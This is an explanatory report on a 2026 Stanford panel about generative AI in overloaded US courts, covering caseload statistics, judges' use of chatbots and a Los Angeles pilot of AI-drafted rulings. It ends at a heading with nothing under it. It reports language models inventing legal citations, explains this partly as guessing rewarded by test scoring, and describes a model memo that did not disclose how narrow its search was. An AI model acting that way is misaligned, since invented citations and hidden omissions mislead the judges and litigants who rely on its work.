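# The April 2026 Stanford CodeX Panel on AI in US Courts under Caseload Pressure

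## What was the Stanford panel, and who took part?

"Beyond Efficiency: Building Reliability into Courtroom Use of Artificial Intelligence" was a panel discussion at Stanford Law School on April 16, 2026. Two California judges (one recently retired), a law professor and the founder of a company that sells AI software to courts discussed how American courts are coping with generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request). Stanford Law School's *Agenda* (2026) lists it from 9:40 to 10:40 am, as the first panel of the day at FutureLaw, an annual conference on law and technology.

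CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, runs the conference. It is a joint research center of the law school and the computer science department, and has spent more than two decades on computational law, which tries to put legal rules into a form that computers can apply. Much of the rest of the day covered the future of law firms and legal reasoning by machine, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026).

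In the programme, Stanford Law School's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), the organizers asked the panel to separate helpful uses of AI in court from harmful ones, without assuming that AI is inherently dangerous or beneficial. They asked how judges and their law clerks can safely use AI for routine drafting, research and managing heavy caseloads. They also asked whether opposing counsel, the filing party or the court bears the cost when a lawyer files a brief with AI-generated errors, and whether AI-assisted legal services can widen access to justice. The last question was how open judges and lawyers should be about their use of AI, particularly when a court replaces a faulty order with a "corrected" one.

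The programme also promised lessons from "the Wingate and Neals cases". Henry Wingate and Julien Xavier Neals, federal trial judges in Mississippi and New Jersey, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers questioned their accuracy. Neals withdrew an entire opinion that contained made-up quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings, according to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026).

### The speakers

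Yvonne Campos was the only sitting judge on the panel. She has served since 2003 on the Superior Court of San Diego County, the county's trial court, and was previously a federal prosecutor. Her conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Hon. Yvonne Campos*, places her in a criminal department. *Yvonne Esperanza Campos*, a directory entry in the California legal newspaper Daily Journal, lists her assignment as felony arraignments, the fast-moving hearings at which people accused of serious crimes first answer the charges.

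Erica Yew was a judge on the Santa Clara County Superior Court from October 2001 until January 23, 2026, less than three months before the panel. She then became chief executive of American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley, a civic leadership organization. According to Stanford Law School's *Erica R. Yew*, she has chaired the Commission on Judicial Performance, which handles complaints against California's judges, and has been a member of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. She has also been on the board of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts across the country.

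Harry Surden, one of the four speakers, is a law professor at the University of Colorado who worked as a software engineer at Cisco Systems and Bloomberg before entering academia. He is also Associate Director of CodeX, the panel's host, according to Stanford Law School's *Harry Surden*.

Shlomo Klapper founded and runs Learned Hand, which makes a generative AI product for judges and court staff. His Stanford Law School biography, *Shlomo Klapper*, lists the Michigan Supreme Court and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County among the courts where the product is "currently deployed", but a press report of the panel, Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026), describes the Los Angeles arrangement as a pilot agreement. Klapper knows the subject well from clerking for a federal appeals judge, but he also has a commercial interest in it, because a court that thinks its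 caseload is unmanageable and ordinary chatbots are unsafe is a likely customer.

No federal judge took part. Surden and Klapper made most of the general comments about federal courts, while Campos and Yew drew on long careers in state courts.

### What they said, and how far the reports can be trusted

The four speakers described courts with too many cases, where judges and lawyers have started using AI before anyone has settled how they should. Campos said her docket can range from one case to 130 in a day, and called state trial courts "the ERs of the legal profession". Some colleagues she had polled use CoCounsel, an AI tool built for legal work, and others use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for quick research or to check the math in child support orders. Saxena (2026) reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that Surden counted at least 1,000 incidents in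 federal courts of lawyers submitting briefs with fabricated citations, and said over 60 percent of federal judges had used AI in their work. Klapper expected cheaper legal services to bring more lawsuits. Yew thought official bodies had issued guidance faster than courts had built the means to follow it. She expected fabricated citations to decline as tools became more specialized, and was much more worried about deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for genuine ones. She said human inspection will soon be nearly worthless against them, and courts will need a bank of university experts to call on. She saw progress in tools for people without lawyers, and in a practice environment that the National Center for State Courts, on whose board she had served, built for judges to try out AI. When someone in the audience asked about penalties, Campos answered that courts have enough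 of them. She could have sanctioned lawyers several times but never had, because they could have responded with a complaint to the Commission on Judicial Performance, which Yew once chaired.

Nearly all of that comes from two reporters. Akul Saxena's article appeared in Broadband Breakfast, a news site that mainly covers internet policy, on the day of the panel. Jack Needham's followed in the Daily Journal on April 20. Needham quoted Campos and Yew at some length, but reported nothing Klapper said and did not mention Surden. Saxena named all four speakers but quoted none of them directly, so the press accounts of what Surden and Klapper said are all Saxena's paraphrases. Their exact words are in the recording of the session, which Stanford posted on April 28.

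If a figure from the panel is wrong, the mistake may be the speaker's or the reporter's. The 60 percent figure comes from a Northwestern University survey. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) states that more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool. "Over 60 percent of federal judges" is a broader claim, and the printed report doesn't show whether Surden put it that way or Saxena shortened it.

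The two reporters also gave different impressions of Campos's poll. Saxena reported that most of Campos's colleagues were unwilling to discuss AI, and that several had given up on it after getting inaccurate answers. The Daily Journal's headline said that judges are using AI, and its story listed what they use it for. These accounts could both be accurate. Campos estimated that 10% to 12% of a bench of 135 judges and one commissioner responded, or about 14 to 16 people, so the poll is little evidence about the other 120. Neither reporter recorded any discussion of the Wingate and Neals cases or of "corrected" orders, although both topics were on the programme.

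### Why a language model can invent a case

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case that does not exist, or an invented quotation attributed to a real one. Fabricated citations matter because American courts decide new disputes largely by following earlier decisions. Lawyers cite cases to support almost every step of a brief, and the judge has to be able to rely on those citations.

Programs like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text until it is good at predicting which words come next. That text includes a great many legal citations, which all follow the same pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number and a year. When a user asks for a case that supports some point, the model produces a string in that pattern, piece by piece. If a suitable case came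 up often in the training text, the string will probably be a real citation. If none did, the model can still fill every slot with something likely, and the result looks just as official. The model can't look the case up unless someone has connected it to a database or a search engine.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a partly statistical explanation of why models produce plausible falsehoods, usually called "hallucinations", instead of saying they don't know. Where a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, ordinary training will lead it to produce some of the false ones. Kalai and colleagues argued that the problem then persists because of how developers grade models. Most tests reward a right answer and give nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right, and a test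 gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main existing tests.

Legal-specific AI tools usually add a search. The software first looks for relevant passages in a database of real cases, and the model then writes its answer from what the search returned. This helps, but *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) concludes from earlier research that it reduces wrong or badly supported answers without eliminating them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) collects the rates. Commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, some of them products whose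 makers had advertised them as hallucination-free. General-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. The two figures come from separate studies with different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, and they cover false or unsupported answers of several kinds as well as invented cases. (The 58% comes from *Large Legal Fictions*, one of the papers for which CodeX awarded its annual prize to the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, a little over an hour after the panel ended.)

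Those studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. Newer models have not reliably done better, at least up to late 2025. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations from one GPT model to the next. *Commit or Abstain?* found that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These results don't show how the models of late 2026 compare.

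Yew's optimism about specialized tools thus has some support, though a person still needs to check a tool that goes wrong on one query in six. Its errors can also be harder to catch. A search is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read the decision to find that a real case has been misquoted or cited for a point it doesn't support.

### State and federal courts

Judges have to fit that reading into their day, and how much time they have depends a good deal on the court. The United States has two court systems, federal and state, and U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* explains how they differ. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials, and above them 13 courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. The president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they typically serve for life. They hear cases about the Constitution, federal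 laws and treaties, as well as bankruptcies and disputes between states.

The states also have their own courts, including roughly 16,000 trial courts in total, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal and State Courts*. States choose their judges by election, appointment or a mixture of the two. A governor appointed Campos, for example, and she has won re-election four times.

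Most cases go to state courts because most of the law that people run into is state law. The Judicial Learning Center explains that the framers of the Constitution wanted a federal government of limited power, so they limited the kinds of cases that federal courts may decide. Most crimes, contracts, injuries, divorces and wills fall to the states. State courts receive more than 95% of all cases filed in the country, according to NCSC's *Court Statistics Project*. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) estimated that 57% of state and local cases in 2022 were traffic matters, many of which take a judge only a minute or two.

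Other hearings are short but serious. At an arraignment, the judge makes sure that the accused person knows the charges and has a lawyer, takes a plea and sets the next date. The judge may also have to decide whether that person goes home, pays bail, wears an electronic monitor or waits in jail. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts, 70% of people in American jails are still awaiting trial. In civil and family cases, the judge reads the briefs, checks the law they rely on, hears the parties and issues an order, which one side's lawyer has often drafted. A judge who has 130 cases to hear in six hours can spend less than three minutes on each, on average. Finding and reading a single cited decision can take longer.

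## How heavy are American courts' caseloads?

Saxena's report of the panel gives four figures on court caseloads: judges have more than 100 cases on some mornings, three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer, eight in ten state court hearings are delayed, and federal filings have risen 346 percent since 2004 with no corresponding increase in judges. A 100-case morning is believable in a court that handles arraignments. The figures on lawyers and delays both appear to exaggerate real findings. The 346 percent is actually the growth in federal civil cases that have been open for more than three years, a much smaller group than all federal filings.

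### A hundred cases in a morning

Saxena did not attribute the mornings with 100 cases to a speaker, but they are consistent with Campos's account of days with as many as 130. Campos was describing her own courtroom, so there is little reason to doubt her. Neither press account shows how often she has that many cases in a day.

A three-hour morning has 180 minutes, so 100 cases get an average of 1 minute 48 seconds each. A judge can handle simple matters faster and give the extra time to hard ones. If 90 of the 100 morning cases take a minute each, the other ten can have nine minutes each, which is still not long to decide whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail.

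Most entries on a long criminal docket are short steps in a case rather than trials, such as a first appearance, a plea, a postponement or a check on whether the two sides are ready. Civil cases also rarely reach trial. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined 925,344 civil cases that 152 courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013. Only 4% ended in a trial, summary judgment (a ruling without trial) or binding arbitration. Another 46% ended in some other kind of judgment, and the researchers thought this was usually because the defendant had never responded. Courts dismissed another third, some probably after a settlement, and recorded 10% as settled. Half of all the cases ended in less than four months.

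### How many cases a state judge carries

The number of cases on a day's docket is a poor guide to a judge's caseload. A judge at arraignments may see a defendant for two minutes and never again, while many civil judges keep a case from filing to the end. Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge who handles civil cases this way, estimated in *Beyond chatbots* (2026) that civil judges in courts similar in size to Schwartz's may have close to 1,000 cases each, or more. The estimate, published in July 2026 in an article urging courts to discuss openly whether AI should help with rulings, rests on an informal survey and a few requests for court records. Schwartz had about 930 cases, of which 890 were "unlimited" cases, the higher-value kind, and a third of one research attorney's time to help with them. Schwartz estimated that a federal trial judge may have roughly 350 cases and several law clerks.

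*Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), a Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 443 judges and court staff, found that judges and law clerks worked an average of 45.5 hours a week, or 2,184 hours over 48 weeks. By a rough calculation, a judge with 930 open cases would have about two hours and 20 minutes a year for each, including hearings, reading and writing. A federal judge with 350 would have a little over six hours. Many cases need no attention for months, and federal cases are often more complicated, so the federal judge's real advantage is smaller. But two hours is not much time if a single contested motion comes with several briefs, each citing a dozen decisions that need to be read.

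State court caseloads fell 27% between 2012 and 2024, according to National Center for State Courts data cited in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). They have risen since the pandemic but remain below pre-pandemic levels. Half of the 116 court professionals who answered the institute's 2026 survey said their caseloads had grown over the previous two years, while only 10% said they had shrunk.

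Both can be true because the survey question covered only the recent rise, and the national total counts every case equally. If the total includes traffic matters, a drop in speeding tickets could lower it a lot without affecting Campos or Schwartz. More than half of the respondents also said the issues they work on had become more complex, which a count of cases doesn't measure.

The evidence on backlogs is mixed too. In the 2025 survey, 35% of respondents said their backlog had shrunk over two years and 20% said it had grown. A year later, about a quarter reported growth and a similar share reported a decline.

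Staffing is a more consistent complaint. In 2025, 68% of respondents said their court had been short of staff in the past year. Shortages were more common in state courts (71%) than in county and municipal courts (56%). In 2026 the overall figure was 59%. That may be a real improvement, but only 116 people responded that year, so the figure could be off by about nine points by chance. Clerks and their staff, who process new cases and maintain records, are the hardest to recruit and retain. One judge told the institute they had lost a clerk altogether for lack of funding.

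Longer hours do not seem to give people enough time for their work. In 2025, about two-thirds of respondents who worked 40 to 45 hours a week said they had enough time for their job, compared with 12% of those who worked more than 50. The most likely reason is that people with too much to do stay late. Respondents most often said they would use any time they gained to manage and prepare cases.

### Three-quarters of litigants without a lawyer?

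This figure probably comes from the same National Center for State Courts study of ten urban counties, in which at least one party had no lawyer in 76% of cases. Saxena, however, reported the panel figure as a share of litigants, not of cases.

The share of cases with an unrepresented party can be much higher than the share of litigants without a lawyer. If 100 cases each have one plaintiff and one defendant, and 76 of them have at least one party without a lawyer, then between 38% and 76% of the 200 litigants are unrepresented. The share is 38% if only one side lacks a lawyer in each of those 76 cases, and 76% if both sides do. The true share in the study was probably nearer 38%, because the party without a lawyer was usually the defendant. Even in small claims courts, which states set up so that people could manage without lawyers, 76% of plaintiffs had one.

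The mistake is easy to make because courts themselves count this way. The National Center for State Courts' *New Definitions and Counting Rules For Cases with SRLs* (self-represented litigants) includes a case in the category if at least one party is self-represented.

Almost two-thirds of the cases were contract disputes, and most of those were debt collection cases or disputes between landlords and tenants. Three-quarters of all judgments were for less than $5,200, so a defendant who hired a lawyer could easily pay more in fees than the case was worth. In a typical hearing of this kind, a company has a lawyer, while the defendant either doesn't appear or appears without a lawyer and doesn't know which defenses to raise. Lawyers were more common when more money was at stake. Both sides had one in 64% of injury and other tort cases.

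The study is a limited guide to courts in 2026. Its cases are more than 13 years old, come from large urban counties and represent about 5% of the country's state civil caseload. It also left out family and criminal cases, including the kind Campos hears.

Self-representation is much less common in federal courts. *Pro Se Automation*, a paper on the subject, cites earlier work by Gough and Taylor Poppe that put the rate at about 11% of federal civil cases, with little change from 1999 to 2018. The rate has since risen. According to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California found that plaintiffs without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil suits in fiscal year 2025, after AI chatbots had come into wide use. That rate covers only plaintiffs, whereas most of the unrepresented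 people in the state study were defendants, so the gap between 16.8% and 76% overstates how much the two systems differ.

### Eight of ten hearings delayed?

Klapper's figure for delays almost certainly comes from a Thomson Reuters Institute survey, and again the unit has changed, this time from people to hearings. In November 2022 the institute surveyed 201 judges and court professionals. Of those who took part in hearings every week, 79% said that delays of more than 15 minutes had affected their hearings, according to *State, county and municipal courts are facing delays, backlogs, and workforce shortages* (2023), an article from NAPCO, an association of court leaders. The share of hearings delayed was far lower. *Digital transformation critical to the future of the U.S. justice system* (2023), Thomson Reuters' press release for the survey, reports an average of ten delayed hearings a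 week, or "almost 20% of their total hearings", so Klapper's figure should have been two in ten.

(Ten hearings making up almost 20% also implies around 50 hearings a week for the average respondent. Campos can have more than twice that many cases in a day, which suggests how unusual a felony arraignment court is.)

The 2025 survey had similar results, and they are detailed enough to test the claim. In a typical week, 77% of respondents experienced delays of 15 minutes or more. Their estimates of the share of their hearings affected by these delays are below.

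| Share of hearings delayed | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 1–10% | 37% |
| 11–20% | 11% |
| 21–30% | 9% |
| Over 30% | 20% |

Even if every respondent was at the top of their band, and the last group saw every hearing delayed, the average share of hearings delayed would be only about 29%, far below 80%.

A 15-minute wait is also a short delay. It matters to a parent who has taken a morning off work, but it is a different problem from a case that takes years. The survey asked separately about delays and postponements of cases, and 24% of respondents saw an increase over two years while 18% saw a decrease. Thomson Reuters sells software to courts, including CoCounsel, which some of Campos's colleagues use. The press release for the 2022 survey recommends several of the company's products as part of the remedy. This commercial interest may help explain why the 79% was among the headline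 findings, but it is no reason to dismiss the numbers.

### What rose by 346 percent

Timothy Tymkovich, a federal appeals judge, gave the 346 percent figure to a House subcommittee in February 2025 on behalf of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. In his written testimony, *Statement of the Honorable Timothy Tymkovich* (2025), the figure is the increase in civil cases pending for more than three years, from 18,280 on March 31, 2004, to 81,617 on March 31, 2024. The federal judiciary repeated the figure with the same meaning in a news item about the hearing, U.S. Courts' *Courts Need More Judgeships, Judge Tells Congress* (2025).

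Filings have grown far more slowly. A rise of 346 percent would have meant almost four and a half times as many new cases as in 2004. According to Tymkovich, district court filings rose 30 percent after 1990, while the number of authorized judgeships rose 4 percent. That is about 25 percent more filings per judgeship. U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress* (2025) puts the increase in filings at 37 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025.

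Old cases can pile up even when filings stay flat. A court that receives 1,000 cases a year and closes 980 will have 200 more open cases after ten years. The number of very old cases therefore measures how far a court has fallen behind, and it can grow much faster than filings.

It is also a measure that a few judges can dominate. By March 31, 2026, the national total had reached 85,476, as U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2026) records in a judge-by-judge list. New Jersey alone had 50,610 of these cases, or 59%. One judge there, Michael Shipp, had 35,696, and another, Claire Cecchi, had 11,396. Two more had over 1,000 each, and every other judge in the district had 80 or fewer. (Julien Neals, who withdrew the opinion with made-up quotations, had 36.)

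The list doesn't include reasons for these concentrations, but the likely cause is multidistrict litigation, in which the federal courts send many similar lawsuits, often over the same product, to one judge for the stages before trial. Thousands of such cases can wait on the same few rulings, so Shipp's total is not 1,000 times the work of a judge with 36 old cases. Even without New Jersey, the country had 34,866 old cases in 2026, nearly twice the national total for 2004. But the 346 percent figure is a poor measure of how much busier an ordinary federal judge has become.

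Tymkovich's figures on waiting times are probably better evidence of strain. In some of the busiest districts, a civil case that goes to trial now takes four or five years from filing to resolution, compared with less than 22 months two decades ago. Criminal cases have slowed too, even though they have priority by law. The median felony case took just under seven months in the year to March 2019 and over 11 months five years later.

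### The argument over new judgeships

The other half of Klapper's claim, that the number of judges has not grown, is accurate. Congress last created a district judgeship in 2003, according to the findings in the Congressional Record's *JUDGES Act of 2024* (2024), and last passed a comprehensive judgeship law in 1990. In March 2025 the Judicial Conference asked for 69 more district judgeships and two more for the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states.

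The Conference bases its requests mainly on "weighted filings", a count that gives more weight to cases that usually take judges longer. It normally recommends a new judgeship only where a district has more than 430 weighted filings per judgeship. The median district had 411 in the year to September 2024, just below the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025). Mass litigation can distort this measure too. Northern Florida had 4,357 weighted filings per judgeship because of lawsuits over allegedly faulty products. The Conference does not apply the threshold mechanically, and it recommended new judgeships for 22 of the 39 districts above it.

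In 2024 Congress passed the JUDGES Act, which would have created 66 district judgeships over ten years. The Senate approved it without opposition in August and the House by 236 to 173 in December, but President Biden vetoed it on December 23. The administration had argued that the new judgeships were unnecessary, that some would go to states where senators had kept existing seats open, and that Congress had not properly considered the help available from senior judges (who are semi-retired) and magistrate judges (who assist the district judges). Tymkovich answered that the Conference already allows for that help. The Conference also treats every vacant seat as filled when it calculates how many judges a district needs, so filling vacancies would not remove the shortage. In mid-May 2026 there were 33 district court vacancies, fewer than half the 69 additional judgeships that the Conference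 wants.

Members of the House reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it that March, but it then stalled. In April 2026, the Federal Bar Association (2026), a lawyers' organization, learned that House leaders were waiting for the outcome of Senate talks before holding a vote. In May it reported that Senator Todd Young was still working on a revised version, possibly without bipartisan support, and that the bill had not advanced in the House.

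## How are state judges using AI to manage their dockets?

State judges mostly use AI for small jobs: checking arithmetic, condensing long files, looking up points of law and writing first drafts of orders. They often use public chatbots for this. A few courts are also testing software that drafts proposed rulings. There is decent evidence that judges use AI in these ways, but much less on how many do or how much time it saves them.

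### Campos's poll

Only about 14 to 16 of the 136 members of the San Diego bench answered Campos's poll. According to the Daily Journal, they use CoCounsel, or the Copilot included with their Microsoft software, to write orders, summarize testimony and do legal research. Some check child support math with Claude because they want something "quick and dirty". Others do research with Gemini or ChatGPT because, they said, CoCounsel can take ten minutes to answer, which is longer than they can wait. Some worried about their data and wanted to own their prompts.

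A poll like this can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. If 15 people answered and all of them used AI, the share for the whole bench could be anywhere from 11%, if nobody else used it, to 100%, if everyone else did. It isn't clear whether the answers overstate or understate AI use, because judges who don't use it may have had nothing to report, and judges who do may have preferred not to tell a colleague. Neither reporter who covered the panel gave the number of judges behind each use, so "some" could mean two people.

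The ten-minute wait behind the complaint about CoCounsel is long enough to hear five or six cases in a 100-case morning. A civil judge preparing in chambers can read something else while a search runs, but a judge with lawyers standing in the courtroom can't. The busiest judges therefore have the strongest reason to choose a tool for its speed.

### What larger surveys show

The Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey covers more of the country. The great majority of respondents used AI at work, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT. Drafting and editing were the most common uses, followed by legal research, for which about half of the judges and law clerks used AI. Judges and clerks were only some of the 116 respondents, so "about half" may rest on a few dozen answers. Only 2% of respondents used AI for scheduling, although many called scheduling labor-intensive or inefficient.

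Courts as institutions had adopted AI much less than the people who work in them. Just over 10% of respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, and more than 70% said it had no plans to do so in the next year. Only 39% said their court offered AI training. In Thomson Reuters (2025), 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI, but that question was looser, so the lower figure for 2026 is not evidence that use fell.

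Roughly a dozen of the 51 California superior courts that answered a reporters' inquiry said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Judges in the other courts may well be using chatbots on their own.

By contrast, one interviewee in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* thought that judges who still explore public tools are "a minority, and it's shrinking". That could be true of judges even if it isn't true of court staff, but it is one person's impression. The same interviewee said that judges' tools and training vary enormously across the country, which fits the survey better.

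Judges and law clerks expected AI to save them just over two hours a week in 2026, and eight hours a week within five years. For a judge with 930 cases, like Schwartz, two hours a week over a 48-week year is 96 hours, or about six minutes per case. Eight hours a week would be about 25 minutes per case. Both figures are users' own estimates, and the institute published nothing on how long people spend checking AI output.

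### What a judge has to check

Whether AI saves a judge time depends on how long its output takes to check, and more important tasks take longer to check. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* describes one-hour interviews in October and November 2025 with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, all early adopters. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who co-wrote the study, told WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that the study began because there was so little data on what judges were doing. All 13 judges insisted that judges must remain "the deciders".

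Several state judges treat AI like an intern and give it only questions whose general answer they already know, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. This is sensible for a busy judge, because someone who roughly knows the answer will usually notice a bad one. But it also makes AI least useful on subjects the judge doesn't know well. The checking times below are rough illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured them.

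Checking arithmetic is the safest use. California sets child support with a formula that depends mainly on the parents' net incomes and the time each spends with the child. A judge who asks Claude to check a figure already has an answer, and if the two disagree, the judge can rerun the numbers in the state's own calculator in a few minutes. Wrong inputs are harder to notice. If the order assumes a monthly income of $6,500 but the pay stubs show $5,600, Claude and the calculator will give the same wrong answer. The judge has to compare the incomes with the evidence, and should also be cautious about entering a family's finances into a public chatbot.

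**Summaries and timelines** save far more time, but at a higher risk. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) includes both among acceptable uses. A judge can check what a summary says against the cited pages, but must read the original to be sure of finding what it leaves out. At two minutes a page, a 300-page file takes ten hours to read, while checking 20 statements in a summary at a minute each takes 20 minutes. Nearly all of the time saved comes from not reading the rest of the file. That is fine before a scheduling hearing, but much less so if one sentence in a deposition could decide the motion.

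Omissions in an AI model's work can be very hard to see. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered public objections to its repeal of environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the model searched a docket of 88,800 comments, went through about 1,200 pages of them and produced a memo with precise citations. Ho and Martin thought it was a strikingly useful start. But when they inspected the model's steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, which a judge could not have known from the memo alone.

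**Legal research** takes longer to check. The judge has to confirm that each case exists, read enough of it to see whether it supports the point, and check that no later decision has overturned it. Checking six cases at five minutes each takes half an hour, so the tool's speed matters less than it seems to. A judge who switches from CoCounsel to Gemini saves ten minutes, but can easily lose that time if the answer doesn't link to the decisions. The switch mainly saves time for judges who already know the answer or who skip the check.

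But general-purpose AI tools can be more accurate than legal-specific ones. Ho and Martin report that a survey tool in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, found less than half as many federal crimes as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121 statutory provisions. In August 2026 they compared the Westlaw tool with Claude Fable 5 on state open-meeting laws, and Claude's answer was more complete and accurate for at least seven of ten states. Surveying statutes differs from answering a quick question about one point of law, so these results don't settle which tool Campos's colleagues should use.

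The wording of a question can also cause errors. When Ho and Martin asked a model a question that misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model based its answer on the mistake. This is a risk for judges who use AI to check whether the parties have misstated the law, which the Texas list also allows. If a judge pastes in a lawyer's inaccurate description of a case and asks whether the case supports the motion, the answer may repeat the error and argue for it persuasively. It is safer to upload the decision itself and ask what the court held.

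Judges also use AI to write **draft orders**. Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that having a draft to build on "always reduces the time, as opposed to starting from scratch". That is plausible for routine orders, which judges have long produced from templates. A judge can check the names, dates and amounts in a one-page order, and confirm that it orders what the judge decided, in a few minutes. A longer order contains findings of fact and citations, each of which needs the same check as in a summary or a research memo. Some judges have already issued orders with false citations.

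**Proposed rulings** carry the most risk because the software suggests who should win. A judge who checks the suggestion properly still has to read both sides' briefs and the main evidence and think the question through, so the software mostly saves writing time.

Language models may be competent at deciding cases. *Judge AI* (2026) and its sequel, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested them on experimental cases that researchers had earlier given to professional judges. In the first paper, GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges had, and legally irrelevant facts influenced it less. Its decisions resembled those of law students. The sequel tested GPT-5 on a different experiment, in which the judges had paid little attention to the law and their rulings looked rather random. Sympathy for one party swayed neither the judges nor GPT-5. But these experiments supplied a complete and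 orderly set of materials, which a trial judge seldom gets. People also disagree about whether judges should always apply the law strictly.

### Learned Hand and the Los Angeles pilot

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing Learned Hand, software from Klapper's company, in February 2026. The software works from the case file, which can include hundreds of pages of motions. It also uses samples of the judge's earlier writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google process the material, and the company's press release says that the platform makes "multiple verification passes". The judge gets summaries, research, analysis and, if wanted, a draft of a tentative ruling. Many California civil judges publish these provisional decisions before a hearing so that lawyers can argue against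 them. Every output links to its sources in the case file, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). The judge decides what to keep. The court's spokesman said this help "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making", as quoted in Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

The links make some checks quick. If a draft states that a contractor missed a deadline on March 3, the judge can click through to the page of the contract or the email that shows it. But a link into the case file may lead only to a lawyer's brief, which proves only that the lawyer made the claim. If the brief cites an invented case, the link to the brief will still work, so the judge has to look up the case in a legal database. Imitating the judge's style saves editing, but it also removes one of the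 cues that somebody else wrote the draft.

Most public information about the contract's terms comes from documents CalMatters obtained. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, and six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool. That is about $52,000 per judge, though the contract may cover more than the current group. The court reviews the tool every quarter. A spokesperson said it must meet the same expectations as a law clerk or research attorney, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Officials would not detail how they will decide whether to extend it to criminal and family cases.

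It is also unclear whether the court has tested the tool on live cases. The court told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that it was "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool". However, the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court refused to say whether the parties know that the tool is being tested on their cases. Old motions are a reasonable place to start, since the judges can compare the tool's draft with the actual ruling. But if the judges have tested it only on old motions, the pilot can't have shortened their dockets yet.

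Three quarterly reviews should have taken place by December 2026, but no results appear to be public. As of May, the company had not published the results of its own accuracy and bias tests. It is therefore still unknown whether Learned Hand saves judges time or makes fewer mistakes than a chatbot.

Some people worry more about the tool's possible expansion than about the pilot. The contract permits its use on criminal motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called both "incredibly important" and did not want to risk an AI error where someone's liberty was at stake. At a lunch in March, two supervising judges said the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences as racially biased. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David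 Slayton, denied any plan to do this, but a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows this use.

Riverside County is running a smaller test under a $10,000 agreement. Seven of its attorneys have access to the tool, which they use mainly to draft research memos and not for tentative rulings. When Klapper asked which work was most painful, the court suggested that for criminal cases he focus on those with "the largest paper records", such as death penalty habeas petitions (challenges to a conviction or sentence). That makes sense for reducing workload, but it also shows how a court that wants to save reading time can end up using AI on its gravest cases, because those have the longest files.

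### A place to practice

The practice environment that Yew praised at Stanford was the AI Sandbox, which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute ran together. NCSC announced it in January 2025 in *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*. Judges could type a question or pick one from a library of examples. They could also upload a document and ask for a summary, or for answers with citations to the text. One request in Nevada Courts' *AI Guide for Judicial Officers* was to identify a document's key elements, such as the motion, the parties and the hearing dates.

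The assistant was based on ChatGPT but ran in the center's own protected part of Microsoft's cloud, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*. The center still told users to enter only public information. Judges could therefore use the Sandbox to learn what a chatbot does well and badly before relying on one in a real case, but not to work on confidential files.

It has since closed. In an undated notice, NCSC explains that courts have become more comfortable with AI tools and that it wants to focus on education and practical resources. Judging by the institute's own 2026 survey, that seems a little early. About a third of respondents said they were not at all knowledgeable about AI, and most had no training from their court.

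### Should courts run their own tools?

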